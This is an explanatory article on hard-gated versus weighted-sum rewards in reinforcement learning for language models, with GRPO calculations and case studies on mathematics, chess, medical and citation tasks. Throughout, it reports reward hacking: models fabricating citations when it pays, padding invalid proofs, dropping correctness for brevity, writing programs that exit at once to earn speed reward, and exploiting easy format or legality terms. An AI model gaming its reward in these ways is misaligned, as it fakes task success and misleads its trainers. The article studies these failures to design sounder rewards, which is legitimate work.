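# Hard-Gated Rewards in Reinforcement Learning: Ending or Zeroing an Episode on Hallucination, Contradiction or Malformed Output

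## What is a hard gate in a reward function?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward, and the program that computes it is the reward function. A hard gate is a pass-or-fail check inside the reward function. If an output fails the check, the reward takes a fixed low value, however well the output does on other criteria. Developers of language models use such checks to catch invented facts, claims that contradict a source and output that software cannot read. The usual alternative is a weighted sum, in which the reward function multiplies each component by a fixed weight and adds the results, so an output that fails on one component loses some points but keeps those it earned on the others.

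Suppose an agent (a language model that can act through software tools) answers questions from a set of supplied documents, and a user asks when a refund went out. The agent gives the right date and answers completely and clearly, but it cites record 4417, which is not in the documents. A weighted sum, with made-up weights, might give 0.6 for correctness, 0.2 for completeness and 0.2 for clarity, and deduct 0.3 for citing a record that doesn't exist, so the answer scores 0.7. Under a hard gate with the same three quality terms, a program searches the documents for the record number, and the answer scores 0 because the program doesn't find it.

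### From a score to a change in the model

The effect of those two scores on the model depends on the training method. The model being trained is the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible output or action. In the usual formal setup, described in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and training aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards up to a maximum length. A rollout is one sampled attempt at a task, from the prompt to the end of the answer or interaction. An episode is the full sequence of steps over which reward adds up. When a model writes one answer and a program scores it whole, the simplest approach is to treat the entire answer as a single action and the episode as one step long.

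Long episodes also often have only one reward. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained an agent that could search Wikipedia up to ten times before answering. The reward depended only on how the final answer compared with a reference answer.

A policy-gradient method samples rollouts and uses their rewards to update the policy's parameters. The trainer compares each rollout's reward with a baseline, and the difference, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update. Tokens in better-than-baseline rollouts become more probable, and tokens in worse ones become less probable. Because the reward enters this calculation only as a number, the checker (the program or model that decides whether an output passes) does not have to be differentiable. It can be a database lookup, a parser or a second language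 model.

Most of the systems in this literature use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes its baseline from several rollouts of the same prompt. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

If every rollout in the group receives the same reward, the numerator and denominator of the advantage are both zero. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy-optimization methods, describes the standard remedy of adding a small positive constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero instead of undefined. The policy learns nothing from such a zero-variance group, and Jayadas and colleagues point out that this is true no matter how many of its rollouts were wrong.

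The table applies the formula to four rollouts of the refund question. Only record numbers are gated, so a rollout with a wrong date loses the 0.6 for correctness but does not trigger the gate.

| Rollout | Weighted sum | Advantage | Hard gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right date, complete, clear, invented record | 0.7 | +0.73 | 0 | −1.18 |
| Right date, incomplete, clear, real record | 0.8 | +1.15 | 0.8 | +1.52 |
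| Wrong date, complete, clear, real record | 0.4 | −0.52 | 0.4 | +0.17 |
| Wrong date, incomplete, clear, real record | 0.2 | −1.36 | 0.2 | −0.51 |

Under the weighted sum, the answer with the invented record scores above the group average, and the update makes answers like it more probable. Under the gate, it scores lowest of the four. The gate also moves the third rollout, a wrong answer with a real citation, from below average to slightly above, because the zero in the first row lowers the mean. A harsher failure value strengthens this effect. If the failed answer scored −1, both wrong answers would have positive advantages (+0.45 and +0.15), and the gap between the second and third rollouts would shrink from 1.35 to 0.60. More of the update would go into separating failures from passes, and less into ranking the answers that passed.

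### The general form

The gate in the example is an instance of a simple rule:

R = r_fail if any check fails; otherwise R = w_1·q_1 + w_2·q_2 + … + w_n·q_n

Here the q terms measure quality, the w terms are their weights and r_fail is a constant. For failure to be the worst outcome, r_fail must be no higher than the lowest score a passing output can get. If the quality terms include penalties, the weighted sum can fall below r_fail, and an output that fails the check then gets a higher reward than a poor one that passes.

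*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) defines a reward of this form for simulated emergency medicine, where an agent works on patient records through 24 software tools. Each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria, some of them safety-critical, such as not ordering a blood thinner for a patient who may have a torn aorta. The reward is 0 if the agent misses any safety-critical criterion, and otherwise it is the share of all criteria met. Claude Opus 4.6 missed at least one safety-critical criterion in 27.5% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 34.0%. Dent reports that the models routinely met ten of eleven criteria and scored 0 because they missed the eleventh. These results come from evaluation, and Dent left training with this reward to later work.

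In *What Broke & Why*, a book about training models on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) gives a search agent's reward as a weighted sum that covers some of the same failures. It adds a correctness score to a grounding score, which measures how much of the answer's wording comes from the retrieved passages, and subtracts penalties for the number of tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. Each term counts whether or not the answer is right. *T²PO* (2026), a method for training agents over many turns, uses a simpler additive design that subtracts one fixed penalty from the task reward when the output breaks the required format.

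A shaped reward adds intermediate or partial credit to guide learning towards the final goal. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a tool call with the right name but wrong parameters earns about 0.33, and a correctly structured call that fails when run earns about 0.66. Shaping and weighting are independent. A weighted sum can consist entirely of all-or-nothing terms, and the quality terms behind a hard gate can give partial credit.

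Between cancelling the other terms and leaving them alone lies the soft gate, a multiplier between 0 and 1 that shrinks them gradually. *HaWMPO* (2026), a robotics method, multiplies the reward R by (1 − α·H), where H is a hallucination score averaged over a short run of actions and α sets how strongly it counts. With α at 0.5 and H at 0.4, the robot's policy keeps 80% of the reward. All three devices can sit in one formula. The reward in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project on reasoning in Cantonese, is

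R = m_lang · g_fmt · (0.5·r_t + 0.5·r_a)

The format check g_fmt is either 0 or 1, so it is a hard gate. The language multiplier m_lang can take any value from 0 to 1, so it is a soft gate against answers in the wrong language or script. The bracket is a weighted sum of the task score r_t and the average r_a of some secondary scores, such as one for the length of the reasoning.

### Three meanings of "short-circuit"

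In programming, short-circuiting means that the computer stops evaluating an expression once its result is known. For rewards, it can mean overriding the score, not computing the remaining terms, or ending the episode.

Dent's reward overrides the score and does neither of the other two. The agent finishes its run and the grader judges every criterion before a zero replaces the average. A hard gate that lets the rollout finish like this is a score gate.

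Some hard gates stop the reward function before it computes the remaining terms. In *IACM-RL* (2026), a method for training tool-calling assistants, a loop of identical calls "short-circuits to -2.0 and returns early". Hugging Face's *DIPG Safety Environment (DIPGSafetyEnv)*, built for questions about a childhood brain tumour, likewise calculates no other rewards after a format failure. Skipping terms saves significant computation when one of them requires a call to a second language model as judge. It doesn't change what the policy learns from that rollout, because the reward is the same either way.

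A termination gate ends the episode at the step where the failure occurs. *Agent World Model* (2026), which trains agents in synthetic software environments, stops a rollout as soon as its validator finds a format error or a server error. *Maco-RL* (2026) adopted a similar rule after two training collapses. Its language-model grader had given full reward to a rollout in which the parser rejected 90 calls over 144 turns. The developers first deducted 0.1 per format error, with a floor of zero, but training collapsed again at step 187. They restarted from step 170 and made the first malformed tool call end the episode with zero reward, and training stayed stable through step 270. This was a single training run, and the new rule changed both the score and the length of failed episodes, so the result cannot show which change helped.

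When the episode is a single answer, overriding the score and ending the episode have the same effect. The checker reads a finished answer, so the reward becomes r_fail and no steps remain to cut off. In a longer interaction, the effects differ. Suppose an episode would run for 20 steps, and at step 3 the agent calls a tool that does not exist. Under a score gate, the agent continues, and the text it writes in the remaining 17 steps enters the update with the same failing reward. Under a termination gate, those steps never happen, so the agent has no chance to notice the mistake and repair it.

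### Punishing a failure and unlocking a bonus

The gate on record numbers takes reward away from an answer that may be good in every other respect. A correctness gate instead holds back secondary rewards, for style, citations or sound reasoning, until the answer is right. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, use one for mathematics:

R = 0 if the final answer is wrong; otherwise R = α + (1 − α) · min(1, p/τ)

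A language model judge scores the reasoning p from 1 to 5, with α = 0.6 and τ = 4. A correct answer earns 0.7 with the lowest reasoning score and 1 with a score of 4 or 5, while a wrong answer earns 0 however persuasive its reasoning. This is the general gate formula with a single check, "the answer is correct", and r_fail set to 0. The base credit and the reasoning bonus replace the weighted sum.

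*HealthCraft* zeroes the reward when a model misses one safety criterion, so the model loses credit for work it did well. When the gate instead tests whether the answer is correct, a model that gets a hard problem wrong receives the same 0 that a plain right-or-wrong reward would give, and loses only the chance of a bonus.

Tu and colleagues added the gate to prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Many of their problems ask for a proof of a stated claim, so a model can copy the claim and pad it with invalid steps that read well. Without the gate, 34.2% of incorrect responses had a reasoning score of 3 or more. Accuracy was 45.65% with the hard gate, 41.30% with a variant that allowed wrong answers some reward, and 39.13% with a plain linear combination. The dataset is small, though. Training used 105 of its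 151 problems, and on the remaining 46, the hard gate's lead amounts to two problems over the variant and three over the linear combination.

A correctness gate can apply to only part of the reward. *StructReward* (2026), a method for reasoning about images and text, multiplies its score for intermediate steps by the correctness of the final answer but adds its format term regardless, so a wrong answer in the right format still earns 0.10. The general formula therefore describes only the gated term of that reward. Verma also uses a soft gate, multiplying the secondary terms by F·σ(F), where F is a word-overlap score between the answer and the reference, and σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The multiplier is 0 at F = 0, 0.311 at F = 0.5 and 0.731 at F = 1, so even a perfect answer receives less than three quarters of the secondary points.

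### Failures as events that a checker can test

All of these designs need a failure that a checker can mark as present or absent. In this setting, hallucination means an invented entity or an unsupported claim. Invented entities are easier to detect, because a program can compare an identifier with a list. *Agent World Model* forbids "hallucinated tools", meaning tool names that are not on the list the server returned. To detect an unsupported claim, a checker has to compare the meaning of a sentence with a source.

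A contradiction is a claim that conflicts with the source. If the refund record gives 3 May and the answer gives 5 May, the answer contradicts its source. If the answer adds that the money went by bank transfer, and no record mentions the method, that claim is unsupported but may still be true. The chess reward in *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) tests for contradiction when it fails a claim of checkmate that doesn't match the position on the board.

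Malformed output is output that a program cannot parse. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a study of instability in agent training, calls a rollout valid if every tool call has correct syntax, the expected argument types and the right special tokens, which separate parts of the output. What counts as malformed depends on the parser. *T²PO* first runs a strict parser that rejects output with missing or duplicated tags, then a relaxed one that tries to recover the intended action from the rejected output. The format gate in *CantoneseLLM v2* goes beyond parsing by requiring exactly one non-empty block of reasoning and rejecting blocks that contain only a placeholder such as "none" or "na".

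Passing such a check means only that the tested event did not occur. Record 4417 might exist but concern a different customer. An answer that cites no records cannot cite an invented one, and a model that abstains, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know, makes no factual claim for a checker to reject. Under the general formula, an abstention receives whatever reward the quality terms give it. If that is zero and r_fail is also 0, an honest "I don't know" and a fabricated record number receive the same reward, and GRPO gives them the same advantage.

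## How can a weighted sum make a failure worth committing?

In a weighted sum, points earned on one term can make up for points lost on another. This is compensation, and because of it an output that fails a check can outscore one that passes. Write the reward as

R = w_1·q_1 + … + w_n·q_n − λ·F

where F is 1 if the output fails the check and 0 if it passes, and λ is the penalty. Compared with a passing alternative, a failure pays whenever it raises the weighted quality terms by more than λ.

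Suppose the agent that answers refund questions cannot find the refund record. Its reward is the earlier weighted sum: 0.6 for correctness, 0.2 each for completeness and clarity, and minus 0.3 for an invented record. If the agent says clearly that it found nothing, it earns 0.2 for clarity. If it guesses a date and invents a record number to support the guess, it earns 0.4 for completeness and clarity, loses 0.3, and gains another 0.6 if the guess is right. If the guess is right with probability p, the agent's average reward for fabricating is 0.1 + 0.6p, which exceeds 0.2 when p is above 1/6. An agent that can narrow the refund down to five equally likely days therefore scores better on average by making up a record.

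### How large the penalty must be

A large enough penalty λ removes this incentive for any single pair of outputs. If every quality term lies between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to W, a failing output scores at most W − λ and a passing one scores at least 0. Every failing output therefore scores below every passing one when λ is greater than W. In the refund reward, W is 1, so a penalty above 1 is always enough. A smaller penalty can be enough if the worst case never arises. The honest answer in the example gets 0.2 for clarity, so a penalty above 0.8 would keep even a lucky fabrication below it.

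The penalty for a failure must exceed the sum of each other term's weight times its range (its highest value minus its lowest), so terms with a wider range require a larger penalty. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026), which presents an NVIDIA training method for rewards with several parts, uses a tool-calling reward that adds a format score of 0 or 1 to a correctness score between −3 and 3. Correctness can therefore change the total by up to 6 points, while format can change it by only 1. If the scorer can still read the tool call, an output in the wrong format scores higher than one in the right format when its correctness is more than 1 point higher. The format term would need a weight above 6 to prevent this.

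### What a gate adds to a large penalty

Once λ exceeds W, the sum already places all failures last. Replacing it with a hard gate then erases the ranking among the failures.

This matters most when every rollout in a GRPO group fails. If four answers all cite invented records, with quality scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and each receives a penalty of 1.1, their rewards are −0.1, −0.3, −0.7 and −0.9. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels the shared penalty and leaves advantages of +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The update therefore makes the two highest-scoring fabricated answers more probable, just as it would without the penalty. A gate gives all four answers the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

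The ablation in *H²R*, the mathematics method that rewards good reasoning only when the answer is correct, comes close to isolating this effect. Tu and colleagues describe their ungated variant only as a pure linear combination. If it kept the same constants, it gave 0.6 for a correct answer plus 0.4·min(1, p/4) for a reasoning score p. A correct answer would then receive at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.4, so the sum would already rank every wrong answer below every correct one. The gate could then change only the ranking among wrong answers.

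That ranking could still have had a large effect on training, because Tu and colleagues sampled only two rollouts per prompt. Liu and colleagues show that GRPO gives the same pair of advantages to any two unequal rewards in a group of two. Two wrong proofs with reasoning scores of 2 and 3 would therefore produce an update as large as a right proof paired with a wrong one. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, 49% of pairs contain two wrong answers, and with the hard gate none of those pairs contributes an update.

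The measured benefit is harder to trust. The accuracies with the hard gate, the soft variant and no gate correspond to 21, 19 and 18 solved problems out of 46. Three training seeds with the hard gate solved 20, 21 and 22 problems, so the soft variant's average is one problem below the worst hard-gate seed. Tu and colleagues give no seed-by-seed results for the other two designs. They also tried nine combinations of the constants α and τ with the hard gate. The combination used in the ablation scored highest, at 45.65%, and the other eight scored between 39.37% and 42.75%. Changing the constants therefore lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.3 points, almost as much at the upper end as the 6.5 points lost by removing the gate, and Tu and colleagues did not run the same search for the other two designs.

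The share of wrong answers with a reasoning score of 3 or more, which the paper calls the "reward-hacking rate", fell from 34.2% with no gate to 18.7% with the soft gate and 0.0% with the hard gate. The zero cannot describe the judge's scores on the test answers, because even if every right answer had scored the maximum of 5 and every wrong answer had scored 2, the average reasoning score would be 0.4565 × 5 + 0.5435 × 2 = 3.37, and the paper reports 3.89. The figure is probably the share of wrong answers that received reward for their reasoning, which is zero under the hard gate by definition. If so, it isn't evidence that the trained model writes fewer persuasive but invalid proofs.

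### Why a gate does not forbid failure

The penalty bound compares individual outputs, but training favours the policy with the higher average reward across many outputs. A policy that sometimes fails can therefore be favoured even when every failure scores below every success.

If a cautious policy never fails a check and has an average quality of 0.5, its average reward is 0.5. A bolder policy has a quality of 0.9 when it passes, but it fails 10% of the time and then scores −1. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.71. The cautious policy earns more only if the failure score is below −3.1.

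In general, if the bold policy fails with probability ε and has quality q_b when it passes, and the cautious policy has quality q_c, the penalty must exceed

((1 − ε)·q_b − q_c) / ε

Rarer failures need larger penalties, so no fixed penalty can rule out every failure rate. In this example, the threshold is 39.1 at a failure rate of 1% and 399.1 at 0.1%.

The trade-off arises only when higher quality brings more failures. If the policy could keep its quality of 0.9 and never fail, it would average 0.9, and training would favour that over both alternatives. But an agent that answers more questions, for example, will usually earn more credit for correct answers and also cite more nonexistent records. As long as it cannot tell which of its citations are wrong, it has to accept some failures or answer fewer questions.

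Standard GRPO weakens the penalty further. It divides by the group's standard deviation, which grows with the penalty. Suppose the policy is still undecided between the two ways of answering, and each group of four has two cautious rollouts and two bold ones. The push towards boldness depends on the sum of the two bold advantages:

| Bold rollouts that fail | Share of groups | Sum of the two bold advantages |
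|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | +2 |
| One | 18% | about −1.15 at worst, however large the penalty |
| Both | 1% | −2 |

The average is at least +1.39, so the update favours the bolder behaviour at any penalty. If the trainer omits the division, as in a variant called Dr.GRPO, the threshold returns to 3.1.

### When the easier reward wins

The same averaging explains how a sum can teach a model to stop solving its task. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) analyses a model with two yes-or-no rewards, a primary one such as correctness and an easier auxiliary one such as brevity. In this simplified setting, the model can aim at either. Aiming at brevity always earns the brevity reward, and the answer is also correct with probability η. Aiming at correctness produces a short answer with probability η and a correct one with probability η + (1 − η)·ρ, where ρ measures how reliably the model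 can do the task when it tries.

With η at 0.1 and ρ at 0.9, a model that aims at correctness is right 91% of the time. If the two rewards have equal weight, it averages 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01 points, while a model that aims at brevity averages 1 + 0.10 = 1.10. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges on brevity from any starting point, as does every rule that treats the two rewards symmetrically and gives credit for earning just one of them. The proof covers an idealised case with a single prompt and expected rather than sampled updates. In one of their simulations, the model starts with a strong preference for correctness over brevity. The share of attempts aimed at correctness first rises and then falls to zero, so early progress under a sum does not show that the sum is safe.

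Giving correctness more weight helps only up to a point. In this setting, aiming at correctness has the higher average reward if

w_A < ρ·w_P

where w_P is the weight on correctness and w_A the weight on brevity. A brevity weight of 0.3 against a correctness weight of 1 is low enough when ρ is 0.9 and too high when ρ is 0.2. The weighting satisfies the penalty bound in both cases, since a long correct answer earns 1 and a short wrong one earns 0.3. The short answer still wins on hard problems because its reward is certain and the correct answer's is not.

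This dependence on difficulty fits what Li and colleagues saw when they trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. Lowering the auxiliary weight delayed the collapse without preventing it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed at another. In one run, they added a point to the correctness reward for any answer under 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, the model trained on this sum gave only a boxed "1", in 8 tokens. The correct remainder is 4, which a model trained on correctness alone reached in 205 tokens. Other models earned a speed reward by writing programs that exited immediately without solving the problem.

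The paper's remedy is to gate the auxiliary reward on correctness. With the gate, GRPO in the same idealised setting instead converges on correctness for any positive auxiliary weight, provided that the model sometimes succeeds. With the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts after training with the gate, compared with 22.0% after training with the sum. The gated model's responses were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. These results come from the method's designers, but the gap between the gate and the sum is far larger than the two or three problems in *H²R*.

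Liu and colleagues also find that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often maximises it whatever the weights, and even a large difference in weight may not prevent this. They recommend giving the easier reward only after the harder one reaches a threshold. In their experiments, this led to better performance on the prioritised objective than a larger weight alone.

### A search agent that scored higher and answered worse

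Verma reports a collapse of this kind in a 4-billion-parameter search agent trained on the weighted sum of correctness, grounding and tool-use penalties. At step 500, the agent's answers were exact matches on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training reward had climbed to about 0.50, but exact match had fallen to about 19.9%. Training broke down at step 1,302, when the agent's outputs grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

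At step 1,000, the agent's grounding was about 88% and it made only about one search per question, which may explain why reward and accuracy diverged. A single search keeps the penalties for tool calls and repetition low, and an answer that borrows its wording from the retrieved passage scores well on grounding even if it is wrong. But several of the test sets contain questions that require two separate facts, and often a second search. Verma attributes the failure to the form of the reward. The agent could gain from every term without answering correctly, so changing the weights would only have changed the mix of easy points it collected. The replacement was a soft gate that scales the behavioural terms by the answer's correctness.

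This is one practitioner's account of a few runs, and its measurements are noisy. Verma at first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset. Two later evaluations of another version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. The book doesn't resolve this 7.7-point gap, which is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%.

In the book's ablations, a run with the linear sum and no gate got worse but did not collapse, so the sum alone was not enough to cause the breakdown. A run rewarded only for correctness did collapse, after the agent began to flood its search tool with calls, and Verma stopped it at about step 600. The secondary rewards were useful in that setting, so dropping them did not solve the problem of how to combine them.

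### Legal moves and false checkmates

Kshirsagar switched from a summed reward to a gated one while training a language model, Qwen3-14B, to play chess. The model first learned to imitate written analyses of 12,002 positions. The first reward used in reinforcement learning was the sum of a term for legal moves and a term for move quality. According to Kshirsagar, the policy exploited the legality term, which was easier to satisfy, and chose worse moves than it had before reinforcement learning. The paper gives no figures for that run.

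The replacement gives −1 for an illegal move, an unparseable output or a false claim of checkmate, and +1 for a correct claim of checkmate. Any other legal move scores exp(−c/120), where c is how much worse the move is than the best one found by the chess engine Stockfish, measured in hundredths of a pawn. A move that loses half a pawn scores about 0.66, and one that loses five pawns scores about 0.02.

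Kshirsagar applied this reward to two versions of the model. One wrote out its reasoning, while the other did part of its reasoning by feeding its internal state back into itself instead of writing words. The table gives results on 100 test positions.

| Model | Legal moves | Stockfish's best move | False checkmates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, before reinforcement learning | 38% | 9% | 28 |
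| Written reasoning, after | 52% | 10% | 0 |
| Silent reasoning, before | 48% | 10% | 19 |
| Silent reasoning, after | 61% | 9% | 0 |

Training made the model play legal moves more often and make fewer false claims, but did not make it better at chess. On 42 positions where the silent version played a legal move both before and after training, the median difference in move quality was zero. Each row comes from a single training run.

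In chess, a gate and a weighted sum can be the same reward, so the results do not show that a gate works better. Adding 1 to every score in the gated reward gives 0 for a failure and 1 plus the quality score for a pass. This is a sum that gives one point for passing the check and adds the quality score only for outputs that pass. Adding a constant to every reward leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so this sum would train the policy exactly as the gate did. Stockfish cannot rate an illegal move, so an additive reward has no natural way to rank illegal moves by quality, and the gate removes no such ranking. The sum that failed must have differed in its weights, the scale of its quality term, or the reward it gave failed outputs, but Kshirsagar does not report those details.

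The study does show how often a model can keep failing under a gate. After training, the better of the two models still made an unusable move in 39 of 100 positions and scored −1 each time. The task requires a move in every position, so a model that cannot tell which moves are legal has no safe option, and a larger penalty would not give it one. False checkmates are easier to avoid, because the model can stop claiming checkmate. When Kshirsagar tested the silent version on 1,000 positions, it made 5 false claims. A third run used the same reward and number of training steps but a different mechanism for silent reasoning, and its false claims fell only from 26 to 15 in 100.

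The 100 test positions also contained no checkmates, so every claim of checkmate was false. A model that had learned never to announce checkmate would have made no such errors.

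## What do the gates check, and how often are the checks wrong?

Checks on written answers are rarely as reliable as a chess program's check that a move is legal. Their mistakes are serious under a hard gate because no other part of the reward can make up for a wrong verdict. A mistake is either a false acceptance, which passes an output that has the failure, or a false rejection, which fails a sound output.

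### Parsing and schema validation

The most mechanical check tests whether a program can read the output. A parser tries to convert the text into structured data from a format such as JSON, which uses named fields and values. A schema check then tests whether the required fields are present and hold values of the right type.

The practitioner's tutorial *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) uses a model that extracts details such as the province and type of event from military press releases about Afghanistan. In one example, the model replies in an ordinary sentence that the event was probably a detention near Kabul. Both details match the reference answer, but the reward is 0 because the reply is not a JSON object.

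A parser cannot detect false content, since an object with an invented date parses as well as one with the right date. It can also reject usable output if its code has a bug or its rules are stricter than the task requires. *ClarifyRL* (Agarwal and Agarwal, 2026) describes such a case from a hackathon project. The project's environment trains a model to ask about missing details before it acts. The model receives a vague request such as "Plan a birthday party", may ask up to six questions, and then submits a plan in JSON.

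A format gate gives a malformed plan a reward of 0. A plan that passes gets a weighted sum, with 0.5 for matching the user's hidden preferences, 0.2 for asking questions that revealed important details, 0.15 for asking few questions and 0.15 for inventing nothing. Because only the format is hard-gated, a plan full of invented details loses at most 0.15 for the inventions, plus whatever it loses if they don't match the user's preferences.

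When Agarwal and Agarwal first evaluated their models, every model scored 0 on all 50 test scenarios. One cause was a parser that took the first closing parenthesis as the end of a tool call, so a question ending in "(in USD)" broke it. The parser also cut questions short at commas inside quoted text. Another cause was the prompt, which contained a sample plan for a software project. One untrained model copied that plan into every scenario, including the event-planning ones.

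After the repairs, the best trained model averaged 0.075 and completed 10 of the 50 scenarios. Before training, the same model averaged 0.063 and completed 9. These differences are small, so the project provides stronger evidence about parser bugs than about the value of its reward.

### Looking up identifiers and citations

A lookup checks whether a name, number or citation appears in a list of real ones. The press-release tutorial has one check for whether a province exists and another for whether it matches the reference. If the release is about Helmand and the model answers Kandahar, the answer passes the first check but fails the second.

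Lookups also reject correct answers that don't match the list's wording. The tutorial's reference data spells one province "paktya" in 197 entries and "paktia" elsewhere, so a plain comparison can fail an answer over one letter. The tutorial handles this with a table of alternative spellings. It also takes its list of 34 provinces from an outside source, because the reference data contains misspellings and entries such as "southern afghanistan" that are not provinces.

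Citations are hard to check because no list of publications is complete. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared 40,840 citations written by language models with the records of four academic indexes and CourtListener, a database of US court cases. It classified 21.7% as real, 42.9% as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. Academic indexes do not cover US case law, so the study treats legal citations with no match in CourtListener as unverifiable. A gap in a database can only cause errors in one direction, by making a real citation look fabricated.

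The designer of a gate has to decide whether unverifiable citations pass. A gate that requires a confirmed match would fail 78.3% of the citations in this study, while one that rejects only citations classified as fabricated would fail 42.9%. The stricter gate rejects real sources that are missing from the databases, and the looser one rewards a model for inventing sources that can't be ruled out using any database.

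Even a perfect lookup does not test whether a source supports the claim attached to it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, notes that tools which check only whether a case exists miss real cases that do not support the stated proposition. In a test reported in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a program confirmed that 98.4% of the cited web pages opened, but only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims. The researchers planted errors to keep the second figure low, so it does not estimate how often models cite badly in normal use.

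### Matching a quotation against the source

A stricter check requires the model to copy the passage it relies on, and a program then searches the source for that passage. DIPGSafetyEnv, the environment for questions about a childhood brain tumour, uses this check after a format gate. Each task gives the model some medical text and a question. Depending on the text, the model should answer from it, report that its sources conflict, or abstain because the answer is missing.

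The main documentation describes three successive versions of the reward. The first looked for keywords about conflict or abstention in the final answer and applied a general penalty for hallucination. It didn't check the model's evidence, so a model could reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. An earlier copy of the documentation on Hugging Face lists format as one of four scored behaviours, with no priority over the others.

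The second version added a "proof" channel, a separate part of the response where the model must quote the exact text that supports its answer. A genuine quotation earns a reward, and an invented one incurs a large penalty. In early experiments, the model had trouble learning the markup that separates the channels, and the environment often could not parse its responses.

The third version therefore checks the format first. A response must contain an analysis, a proof and a final answer, in that order. With the documentation's values, a response that breaks this structure scores −10 and the environment calculates no other rewards. A response with the right structure earns +10, and the environment then applies the second version's checks on the quotation and the answer.

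Hugging Face describes only the format check as a gate, so an invented quotation still appears only to lower the total score. The sample settings in *DIPG Safety Environment for OpenEnv*, a standalone package of the same environment, set the penalty for an invented quotation at −10. A well-formed response with an invented quotation would then score 10 − 10 = 0 before its answer is checked, while a malformed response would score −10. Early in training, when many responses are malformed, GRPO could therefore reinforce well-formed responses with invented quotations.

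The package's benchmark suggests that under other settings, malformed responses can score higher than hallucinated ones. Mistral 8B averaged −15 over ten responses, and the environment classified all ten as hallucinated. If malformed responses scored −10 in that test, at least one well-formed response must have scored −15 or lower. A model that could not quote accurately would then get a higher reward by breaking the format.

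An exact-match check accepts any real quotation, even one that is irrelevant to the answer or omits a qualification in the next sentence. It also rejects faithful paraphrases. Some correct responses have no obvious passage to quote. If the text does not contain the answer, it may not have a sentence that says so, and when two sources conflict, the evidence is spread over both. In the documentation's usage example, the proof is "The information is conflicting", which reads like a conclusion about the sources. Unless that sentence appears in the medical text, the check would reject it as an invented quotation.

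The standalone package has a fourth version that tries to reduce these false rejections. It accepts a proof that is at least 85% similar to some part of the source, as measured by difflib, a text-comparison module in the Python programming language. Difflib's standard similarity score is

similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. Suppose the source contains the sentence "The drug did not improve survival in this group." If the model leaves out "not", 44 characters match and the combined length is 92, so the similarity is 96% and the false quotation passes. "Survival in this group was no better with the drug" preserves the meaning but reaches only about 60% at best, so it fails. The looser rule forgives small changes in wording, and in a medical text a small change can reverse the finding.

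Hugging Face calls the format-first design the "most robust version of the environment" but reports no comparison with the two earlier versions. The standalone package repeats the claim and adds a benchmark with 11 entries, seven of them based on ten responses each. The benchmark does not test the claim, because it compares existing models instead of training the same model under different versions of the reward.

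### Judging whether a source supports a claim

A checker has to compare meanings to accept paraphrases and still catch a missing "not". A language model used as a judge decides whether the source supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. A gate can fail only contradicted claims, or unsupported ones as well. The judges tested by Leung and colleagues were instructed to apply the stricter rule, counting contradicted, missing and unverifiable facts all as failures.

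The researchers built a long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and altered about 60% of its claims. They changed dates, inserted negations, swapped causes and effects, and exaggerated or understated findings. One altered claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum, but the calculus textbook it cites defines the series as an infinite sum.

A program extracted 624 claim-citation pairs from the report. Six language models labelled each pair for relevance and factual support, and a human reviewer checked every decision and settled the disagreements. Leung and colleagues then compared the labels with the verdicts of eight judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

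When checking factual support, the judges wrongly rejected 18.3% to 47.0% of the supported citations. They were much better at catching altered claims, rejecting about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all the negations. Those detection rates cover only altered claims, but many unaltered claims also lacked support, since more than 80% of the citations failed to support their claims and only about 60% of the claims were altered.

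The judges with the lowest and highest false-rejection rates had similar overall scores on F1, the study's main measure: 0.671 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.649 for GPT-OSS-120B. F1 combines the share of accepted citations that deserve acceptance with the share of deserving citations that the judge accepts. The judges' false-acceptance rates on factual support can be calculated from the reported F1 scores, false-rejection rates and share of supported citations.

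| Judge | F1 | Supported citations rejected | Unsupported citations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 18.3% | about 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 47.0% | about 2% |

As a gate, GPT-OSS-120B would block almost all unsupported claims but would also reject almost half of the good citations. GPT-5.4-mini rejects far fewer good citations but lets through about six times as many bad ones. A designer can't tell from F1 alone whether a judge is strict or lenient.

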